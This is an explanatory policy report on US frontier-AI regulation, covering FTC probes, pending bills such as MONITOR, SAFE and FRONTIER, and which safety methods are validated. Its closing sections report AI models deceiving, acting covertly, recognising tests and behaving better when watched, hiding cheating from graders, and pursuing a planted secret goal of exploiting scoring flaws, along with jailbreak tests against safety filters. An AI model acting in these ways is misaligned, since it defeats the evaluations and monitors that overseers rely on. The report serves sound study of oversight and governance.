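Insurance becomes a gatekeeper only if a company cannot operate without it. Drivers in most American states must have insurance, and so must operators of nuclear plants. A frontier developer that dislikes an insurer's conditions can generally go without and pay claims from its own money. If a law required developers to insure against catastrophes, insurers might refuse to sell the cover at any price, and the law would then work as a ban. Or they might sell it but set conditions without the data to know which ones help.

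### Government as a demanding customer

A large buyer can also insist on safety. In 1964 Congress told the General Services Administration, which buys goods for federal agencies, to write safety standards for the cars it purchased. The standards covered features such as padded dashboards and backup braking. Carmakers began fitting several of these features to cars sold to the public, and within a few years federal law required many of them in all new cars.

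Federal agencies already buy cloud computing on similar terms. Under the FedRAMP program, a supplier generally has to meet a published list of security controls and have an outside assessor check them. The program can cover an AI model sold as a cloud service, but its controls protect government data and systems, and the assessment does not test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

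In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to include terms on truthfulness and political neutrality in contracts for language models. No government or large corporate buyer appears to have publicly required a named test of a frontier model's dangerous abilities as a condition of purchase in 2026.

A powerful customer may want fewer safeguards. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic arose after the company refused to drop limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic could refuse because it would lose one customer but keep the right to sell its models to everyone else. A developer could turn down a contract that demanded more safety for the same reason.

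### When a broken promise counts as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, can act against a company that misleads its customers, even unintentionally. The FTC has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choice.

Suppose Company B, the imaginary developer that promised four weeks of outside testing but cut it to three, had advertised that promise. A hospital that chose its model because of the advertisement would have been misled, even if the model turned out to be safe. The FTC would have a harder case if the promise appeared only in a long policy document that few customers read, or if the company had said only that it took safety seriously.

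The FTC can also act against "unfair" practices even when a company has broken no promise. It must show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the agency has used its authority against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect customers' data.

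Those cases show how the FTC could make a safety method compulsory. Its data-security orders have often required a company to run a written security program and hire an outside assessor every two years, typically for 20 years. A similar order could require an AI developer to monitor its agents or accept independent testing. It would bind only that developer, but competitors might adopt the same measures to avoid an order of their own. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order.

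State attorneys general are using similar laws. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that the eight states accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk. Florida wants a court order that would, among other things, stop the company from calling ChatGPT "safe, accurate, or reliable". OpenAI could obey that part of the order by changing its advertisements without changing the chatbot.

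The FTC opened its own AI investigation in summer 2026 and confirmed it on September 30. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the agency wanted documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and planned to make senior executives testify. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable if the agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone.

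*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FTC confirmed the investigation but did not say whether it had found any violation. The subpoenas gather evidence for a possible lawsuit and do not require either company to hold back a model while the FTC decides whether to sue.

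## Which proposed laws would make release depend on safety evidence?

The FTC would usually sue after a model was on sale. Several bills in Congress would have the government examine frontier models earlier, and one of them, the MONITOR Act, would reportedly keep a model off the market until a regulator approved it. None of the bills had become law by early December 2026.

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, introduced in the Senate that December, proposed an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to the program before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, but that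 requirement alone would not make release depend on passing the tests.

After the summer's break-ins by AI agents, lawmakers became more ambitious. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals: the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

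The table's information on MONITOR and SAFE comes from Hashim and colleagues. The FRONTIER column describes the original July version, as explained in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Reps. Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
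| Who is covered | Developers of advanced models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the strictest duties for the biggest |
| Who tests or reviews | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the company | The developer tests, and a verification organization reviews the biggest developers |
| Against what standard | Evaluations set up by the new regulator | Safety standards set by the government | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
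| Does internal use count? | Approval applies to release | Yes, testing comes first | Yes, in safety frameworks and emergency orders |
| Who must act to stop a release? | Nobody, since the developer needs approval | The commerce secretary | The commerce secretary |
| What if officials do nothing? | The model stays off the market, unless the law sets a default | A model that has been tested and meets the standards can apparently go on sale | The model goes on sale |

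### MONITOR would require approval

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Their description fits what happened in July, when OpenAI waited for official agreement before launching GPT-5.6 widely. A statute would also give this practice the clear legal basis it now lacks.

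MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Schiff wants compulsory rules because he thinks there is too much profit at stake, and too much pressure to keep up with rivals, for voluntary restraint to last. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its promise to pause. An approval law would ease the pressure from rivals because every company selling in the United States would have to wait. It would do less about foreign competitors that sell elsewhere.

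MONITOR would probably make developers produce safety evidence they otherwise wouldn't, since they could not sell a model without it. Its effect on safety methods is less certain, because a developer could normally choose the cheapest method that produced the required result.

The regulator could make a method compulsory by writing it into the conditions for approval. The verification organizations might also come to expect a particular method. If they regularly asked for logs from a monitoring system, a developer without one would face awkward questions and delay, much as a maker of flight software does if it ignores DO-178C. Approval alone would not make a method compulsory or lead the verification organizations to expect it.

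Senator Schiff's September 2026 essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also supported independent monitors working inside AI companies. They could influence development methods more directly than a test of the finished model could. For example, they could notice that nobody was watching an agent during training, even if the model later passed every test.

### What should happen when a review runs late?

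An approval law is much weaker if it allows a product to be released when the regulator misses its deadline. Until 1962, a new drug could go on sale if the FDA missed its deadline, but since then it has had to stay off the market until the FDA approves it. A licensing law for AI also has to specify whether a developer can release a model if the regulator hasn't decided in time.

Suppose the regulator has 60 days to review a model, and on day 50 the testers realize that the model has been recognizing their tests. Repeating the tests will take six more weeks. If the law allows release by default, the model goes on sale on day 61, before anyone knows whether it is safe. If the law treats a missed deadline as a refusal, the developer has to wait, perhaps through no fault of its own, while a rival whose review finished on time takes its customers.

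Release by default also gives developers a reason to submit incomplete applications and answer questions slowly. An AI law could copy the FDA's check that an application is complete before a full review starts, and could let the regulator extend the deadline once if it published its reasons. These rules would limit the delay without allowing a model's release just because the tests were difficult.

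The original FRONTIER Act's default favors the developer. The commerce secretary could suspend a model on a preliminary finding, but the order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. If officials needed 50 days to finish their investigation, the model could return on day 46. This protects companies from open-ended suspensions, but the government has to finish its work on time to keep a dangerous model off the market.

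### SAFE would set standards and limit growth

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a current Republican sponsor. Rep. Sara Jacobs' office published an outline of it on November 19 (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said developers should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. Jacobs described civil penalties for violations and emergency authority to stop dangerous models.

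Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies deployed them internally or externally. Testing before internal deployment matters because several of the summer's incidents involved models that were not yet on sale. California officials, by contrast, get only the company's summary of the risks from such models.

Models would also have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues judge SAFE the strongest of the three bills, even though only MONITOR requires approval. Their ranking is reasonable if the standards are demanding, because an approval requirement is only as strict as the test a model must pass. But unlike a drug company, an AI company that met the standards would not need an official's approval.

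SAFE is also the bill most likely to regulate safety methods directly, because a government standard could require a particular method, such as continuous monitoring of AI agents, as well as a result. Hashim and colleagues don't say which kind of standard the draft favors, but they quote one power that comes close to requiring a method. CAISI could require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which a regulator might use, for example, to require that a person approve each experiment before an AI system runs it.

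Another power would let CAISI make a company specify and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into building models. It is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the two powers together would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on resources would be easier to check than a limit on capabilities. For example, a company that used 10²⁷ operations to train its last model might agree to use no more than three times as many for the next. Inspectors could check this from the company's computing records. But if its researchers also found a way to get twice as much from each operation, the new model would be equivalent to one trained with six times the computation using the old methods. A limit on capabilities would catch that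 improvement, provided the tests measured it correctly and the model did not hide its abilities.

In the wording that Hashim and colleagues quote, the company specifies the limit. If CAISI could not reject a lax limit, the rule would resemble the state laws, under which a developer writes its own promises and then has to keep them.

A separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would require much less. It would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The office presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The tracking would produce information needed to apply a limit like SAFE's, but the bill summary mentions no power to slow anyone down.

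SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. The secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect 18 months after the president signed the bill. A frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This could help a company in Hugging Face's position, which might otherwise have to prove that the developer had been careless. Like other liability rules, it would still depend on the developer being able to pay.

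### FRONTIER weighs benefits against catastrophe

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that they divided the draft into separate bills because it would have had to go through as many as eight House committees. They introduced the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on July 23.

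The original bill has three tiers:

- Every developer of a model above 10²⁶ operations must report safety incidents and publish a report on each new model.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years, must also hire a licensed verification organization.

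Counting spending brings in some companies that the state laws regulate lightly. A startup that earned $40 million a year while spending $2 billion over three years on models would count as large under FRONTIER but fall far short of California's $500 million revenue threshold.

Under FRONTIER, a large developer would need certification only that it followed its chosen framework, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. For a very large developer, the verification organization would also judge whether its safety practices were good enough. Illinois's auditors will mostly check whether a developer followed its framework, so FRONTIER goes further for the biggest companies.

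The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its original text, defines good enough mitigation as ensuring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, counting both the probability and the size of each. This sounds like the FDA's test for drugs, but it could be much more permissive for a general-purpose model. If a model were expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and had a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, its expected harm would be $10 billion. The model could pass because its expected benefits would be ten times greater.

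The people who bear the risk may also get few of the benefits. A patient with cancer can decide whether a drug is worth its side effects, but someone killed in an attack planned with an AI model may never have used the model. FRONTIER's test adds up everyone's gains and losses without giving extra weight to people who had no choice about taking the risk.

Verification organizations would have stronger reasons to be careful than ordinary auditors do. To get a license, an organization would have to submit a plan describing its tests and methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the license if models the organization verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless the organization showed that it had found the problem and recommended a fix that the developer did not carry out. The organization could also lose its license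 if new technology made its methods obsolete.

This could spread validated safety methods indirectly. If three verification organizations believed that token-by-token monitoring prevented escapes by AI agents, each would have a reason to recommend it in writing. A developer that ignored the advice would leave a record for regulators and for lawyers in any later lawsuit. The bill calls for rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, but it lists them among the rules for licensing verification organizations, so they might not bind developers.

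The bill would also require the Commerce Department to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Each large developer would have to explain how it incorporates widely accepted methods of reducing risk. This would give officials some influence over methods, although Trahan's office describes the department's power to write rules as narrow. It is unclear whether the department could require a specific technique or only require that the framework discuss a topic.

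None of these reviews would delay a launch. If a verification organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. But if the organization found that protections were inadequate and the danger was not imminent, the model could still go on sale.

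FRONTIER would cover incidents that the state laws often miss. Theft of model weights and loss of control would both count as critical safety incidents even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under this definition.

The bill could weaken over time because the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. AI researchers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computation, so a future model might be as dangerous as today's while staying below 10²⁶ operations. The European Commission, by contrast, can cover models below the EU's threshold.

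The original timetable would be faster than SAFE's. If the law were signed on March 1, 2027, the department's first rules would be due in late August, and large developers would need frameworks and audits by March 2028.

Trahan has since revised the bill. The new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not signed on to the revision, though Trahan said she was still talking to him.

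### A kill switch as a required safety method

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, is the clearest attempt to require a particular safety method, though it does not deal with approval. It would make major developers build and maintain the ability to shut down their own models. They would also need to be able to take smaller steps, such as refusing new requests, cutting off users or disabling a single capability, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

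The bill covers systems that would cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and bring in at least $500 million a year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a developer to act after certain incidents, such as an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or concealing its actions from monitors. Unintended behavior that caused ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage would also qualify. Several other proposals set these thresholds much higher, at 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage.

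Inspectors can test a shutdown system by asking a developer to switch off one ability for an hour. But the switch would control only the developer's own computers, so it would not stop a stolen copy or a model that had moved itself elsewhere. It would also do little about harm done before anyone noticed.

### What Anthropic and other developers propose

In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers. A spokesperson quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* said the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models". It would require testing and outside evaluation, and developers would have to publish their findings and maintain strong security.

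Under the draft bill described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers. Developers could pay the evaluators directly, provided the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it, as under FRONTIER.

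Anthropic's draft differs mainly from the original FRONTIER Act in when the government would have to defend a suspension. Under FRONTIER, the secretary could suspend a model first and defend the decision afterwards. Anthropic's draft would require the department to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., before a model could be suspended, so the model might stay on sale while the two sides argued. The draft would also require the danger to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

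After the Fable suspension, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, since a judge would have asked the government for evidence. But courts lack expertise in AI, and officials would have to show them an imminent danger using tests that are still unreliable. The draft would also stop any other federal agency from halting a model on its own.

FRONTIER's original text has a similar clause, which makes its emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. This clause might not have prevented the Fable suspension. The government cited the risk of foreign military use, so it could have argued that the clause did not apply.

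Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than FRONTIER. That assessment came before Amodei published a more demanding set of principles on November 30. As Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports, Amodei proposed:

- compulsory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally.
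- independent testing, with government authority to block models judged unsafe.
- evaluators inside each company, with "employee-like access".
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further.
- possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.

The waiting period is easier to enforce than a limit on capabilities, because officials only need to check a date. If each generation of models took four months to build with the help of the last one, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to about seven months. But the wait would end whether or not the evaluators had finished, so it would slow development without making the next step depend on safety evidence, unless the government used its power to block the model in the meantime.

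In one respect, the principles would apply earlier than drug approval does. The FDA asks for a risk assessment before a company tests a new molecule on people, not before chemists make it. Amodei wants one before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. The assessment would have to rely on predictions from earlier models and on the developer's plans for security and oversight, so officials would learn more from it about the developer's methods than about results.

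OpenAI has also called for mandatory federal rules and published a blueprint for them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of the blueprint, points out that the plan relies on private assessors who would have to build their profession from nothing. It suggests that government testing might be quicker and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers. SAFE would use government testing, whereas MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on private organizations.

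The critique's sharpest objection is about enforcement. OpenAI's blueprint would leave developers liable for severe harm, without blanket protection from lawsuits, and its other duties would be enforced through this liability. But the blueprint states liability only as a single principle. Someone would still have to write the legal standard, including what a victim must prove and which precautions a developer should have taken.

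Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the industry. Standards can be strict even with industry funding. Company fees pay for part of the FDA's work, and a private body wrote DO-178C, but in both cases a government agency decides whether the evidence is good enough. A standards body without a regulator behind it would resemble the September accord, under which the companies write the rules and their auditors will check compliance.

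Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, has called for AI to go through an approval process like the one for drugs. Of the three main bills, MONITOR comes closest to that.

Democratic Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would require every AI company to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities and win approval before release. Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury. Jayapal has published a framework but not a bill, and the framework does not define "AI company".

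### What opponents say

Technology groups object most strongly to outside access. The trade group NetChoice warned that audits and data sharing under the Great American AI Act could expose trade secrets and private records, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The concern is reasonable because a verification organization might work for several rivals and see unredacted documents from each. Confidentiality rules like those in Illinois could reduce the risk.

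AP reports that Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the AI industry, which he considers vital to global competition and the stock market. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute replied that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful. Her institute wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers. If she is right, waiting for better evidence of danger could make that evidence harder to collect.

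Other critics think the main bills would not do enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI, meaning systems that exceed human abilities. Casar rejected Amodei's proposals because they would slow the development of such systems without stopping it. Under a ban, unlike an approval law, no amount of safety evidence would let a company proceed.

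### The dispute over state laws

Congress can preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Its sponsors aimed this clause at the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect children from it.

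One national law would be simpler for developers than several state laws. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised FRONTIER's uniform standards as an alternative to a "fifty-state patchwork". FRONTIER also has larger penalties. A large developer that broke its own framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

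But preemption would keep states from improving on the federal law if it proved weak. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the draft would do more harm than good because it preempted state laws so broadly. The preemption clause would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. It also reached beyond catastrophic risk. According to Saxena, it would have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

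In June, Anthropic said that without a strong federal law, states "should retain full authority to legislate". But its October draft federal law would override state rules on risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. The two positions are consistent only if the draft counts as a strong federal law, which its critics dispute.

The newest bills largely drop preemption of this kind. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling", and none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Dropping preemption removes one objection from safety advocates, but also the main benefit many companies hoped to get from a federal law.

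### Prospects in the next Congress

Bills introduced in 2026 expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so Schiff and the others will have to reintroduce theirs. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on FRONTIER in November and a floor vote on a combined AI bill in December. The House had not voted on FRONTIER by early December.

The elections improved the chances for new rules. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than catastrophic risk, since voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data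 centers.

Democrats still cannot pass a strong law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override the veto.

Some Republicans support such proposals. Maloy co-sponsors SAFE, Moran co-sponsors the Kill Switch Act, and Mike Lawler has joined the Democrat Josh Gottheimer on the American AI Security Act. But Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has blocked a bill to create an AI Safety Board. Cruz will hand the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee to a Democrat in January. He will then have fewer ways to stop such bills, though a minority can still delay most legislation.

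Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it because it could take work away from them. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members from both parties, plans to help write bills, but it cannot send one to the House floor.

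Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. If several of them passed laws stricter than Illinois's, developers might accept a more demanding federal law in return for a single set of rules, and Congress could again offer preemption of state laws in negotiations.

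## Are there validated AI safety methods that a regulator could require?

Several bills before Congress would let officials set safety standards for frontier models, and the European Commission can already require safeguards in some cases. To use these powers well, officials need to know which methods work. Researchers have built safeguards and training techniques that greatly improve models' test results, but nobody appears to have measured how much serious harm any of them prevents in real use. The evidence is best for safeguards that stop people from getting help with weapons. It is weaker for training meant to make models honest, because some models can tell when they are being tested.

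### What a regulator would have to know

Before requiring a safety method, a regulator needs a clearly defined harm, a test that predicts that harm in real use, and evidence that the method reduces it. Seat belts meet all three conditions. The harm is death or injury in a crash. Engineers can crash a car with a dummy inside and measure the forces on its head and chest. Records of real crashes show that people who wear belts are much less likely to die.

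*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examines whether the measurements in AI companies' safety frameworks are consistent and capture the danger they are meant to measure. The problems Kasirzadeh found in the first version of Anthropic's framework included numerical thresholds without a rigorous justification and the limits of red-teaming as a way to measure danger.

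The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises similar doubts about red-teaming and benchmarks. The results of red-teaming can depend on who the attackers are, what instructions and tools they have, and how many rounds of attack they get. Even if the attackers find nothing, the risk may still be high. Once many models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, the scores are little help in judging which model is safer.

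Catastrophes are also too rare for regulators to judge a safeguard by counting them. Suppose that, without safeguards, criminals would use AI to carry out a biological attack once every 20 years on average. A country that introduced a safeguard and then saw no attack for five years would have learned little, because it would have had about a 78 percent chance of seeing none without the safeguard. Regulators therefore have to rely on surrogate measurements, which the CAST trial of heart-rhythm drugs showed can be badly misleading.

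### Safeguards against biological misuse

Safeguards against weapons research come closest to meeting the three conditions, because experts can attack them directly. The best-known example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company treats as a minimum standard in its own framework. Anthropic trained these filters on examples of permitted and forbidden requests that AI models wrote from a list of rules.

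In a test published in early 2025, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, but none found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on every question.

That version of the filters also refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic built a more practical one and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated attacks. The new filters cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The model refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests, and the filters added about 24 percent to the cost of running the model.

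Anthropic then invited the public to attack the new version in a challenge about chemical weapons. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

A period without a successful attack is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If nobody finds a universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours of trying, a regulator can be 95 percent confident only that similar people would find one less than once every 1,000 hours. Criminals of the same skill who spent 20,000 hours a year trying might still find as many as 20 a year. Airliner designers have to show that a catastrophic failure is about a million times rarer than once every 1,000 hours.

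*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes Anthropic's tests of a later, improved version of the filters. Attackers had to use a single strategy to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions covering several kinds of harm. An AI grader counted an answer as a success if it earned at least half as many points as the model's answer without safeguards. Anthropic reported that the system gave strong protection over more than 1,700 hours of attacks while refusing only 0.05 percent of ordinary requests.

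Such a result depends heavily on judgment about how to score attacks. Under this scoring rule, an answer that earns 40 percent of an unprotected model's score counts as a failed attack. That answer might be useless to an amateur but could give a trained biologist the one missing step. The total number of hours is also approximate because the attackers reported their own time.

The tests show that the filters make dangerous answers harder to get. A larger gap is that the tests don't measure how many attacks this prevents, because nobody can ethically run a trial with real terrorists. The filters also work only while the model stays on computers its developer controls, because someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters.

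Every safeguard has gaps, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that several independent layers, including controls on the materials needed for a biological attack, can together offer much stronger protection. For example, if filters miss one dangerous request in 20 and checks on synthetic DNA orders miss one dangerous order in 10, both will fail about once in 200 attempts, provided the failures are unrelated. They may not be, because a skilled attacker who knows how to get past the filters may also know how to disguise an order.

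The evidence would support requiring safeguards to withstand a set amount of attack by independent experts. It gives less support to requiring a particular kind of filter, since Anthropic replaced its own design within about a year.

Passing such a test would also not show for long that the safeguards work, as Anthropic found when a jailbreak led to Fable's suspension days after its launch. That dispute was about hacking rather than biology, but developers test safeguards in both areas in much the same way.

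### Training models not to deceive

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which tested whether training can make models more honest. The researchers looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. For example, a model might secretly break a rule, or answer questions badly on purpose so that its developers underestimate its abilities.

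The researchers wrote a short set of principles against covert action and trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about them before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 situations not used in training. The rate of covert action fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini, though some serious failures remained.

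This effect is large and the harm is reasonably well defined, but the test may not predict real behavior. The models' written reasoning often showed that they suspected they were being tested. The more aware they were of this, the fewer covert actions they took. The researchers could not rule out that this awareness caused part of the improvement.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a trained model recognizes 95 of every 100 tests and never acts covertly in them. It mistakes the other five for real work, where it acts covertly 8 percent of the time. Its overall rate of covert action would be 0.4 percent in testing, the same as o3's after training, but 8 percent in real work. If the rate had been 13 percent in both settings before training, the tests would show a fall of 97 percent, while the fall in real work would be less than 40 percent.

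Nobody has shown that o3 recognized anything like 95 percent of its tests. But the score of 0.4 percent alone can't show whether the model has become honest or has only learned to behave well when it detects a test. Drug researchers have to guard against patients' hopes influencing a trial, but a drug can't act differently because it is being tested.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Apollo has declined to treat its results on one Claude model as reliable evidence for the same reason.

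In guidelines from late September 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers track how often a model recognizes that it is being tested and set a rate at which they would stop further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A regulator could require this, but the measurement depends partly on the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers, and a model could recognize a test without mentioning it there.

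Careless training could make this worse. If developers penalize a model for writing that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to keep cheating without writing about it. OpenAI therefore recommends that the automated graders that score a model during training not see its reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a related safety check that measures how reliably the company's monitors can detect bad behavior from a model's reasoning and actions.

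A failed safety test is easier to interpret than a passed one. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If a model misbehaves even when it might suspect it is being tested, there is little reason to expect better from it in real use. Current tests may therefore justify holding a model back even if they are not yet good enough to justify releasing one.

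Astra also shows that a newer model can be less honest than the one before it. A training method that worked on o3 in 2025 would need new tests on each later model before a regulator could assume it still worked.

### Audits by people and by AI

An alignment audit looks for hidden problems in a model's goals or behavior. Researchers can test auditors by planting a problem and seeing whether they find it. Anthropic did this in a 2025 study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The company trained a model to pursue the secret goal of exploiting flaws in the automated scoring systems that developers use in training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

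Three of the four teams found the secret goal. The team that failed was the only one limited to exchanging messages with the model, without access to its weights or training data. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an outside auditor's access matters at least as much as their skill.

Later in 2025, Anthropic gave AI agents a similar task. A single agent found the planted goal in 13 percent of its investigations. When a system combined the findings of many agents, the figure rose to 42 percent.

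A regulator can use these figures to see how often an audit misses a known problem. If an auditor catches fewer than half of planted flaws, a clean report from that auditor should not reassure anyone. Even a good score would not fully validate an audit, because a goal that researchers plant may be easier or harder to find than one that develops by accident.

AI agents can also look for ways to fix a problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to work on ten known faults, including deception, excessive agreement with users and obedience to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and spend about half an hour applying it to a small model. A separate program then scored the result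 on three to five benchmarks.

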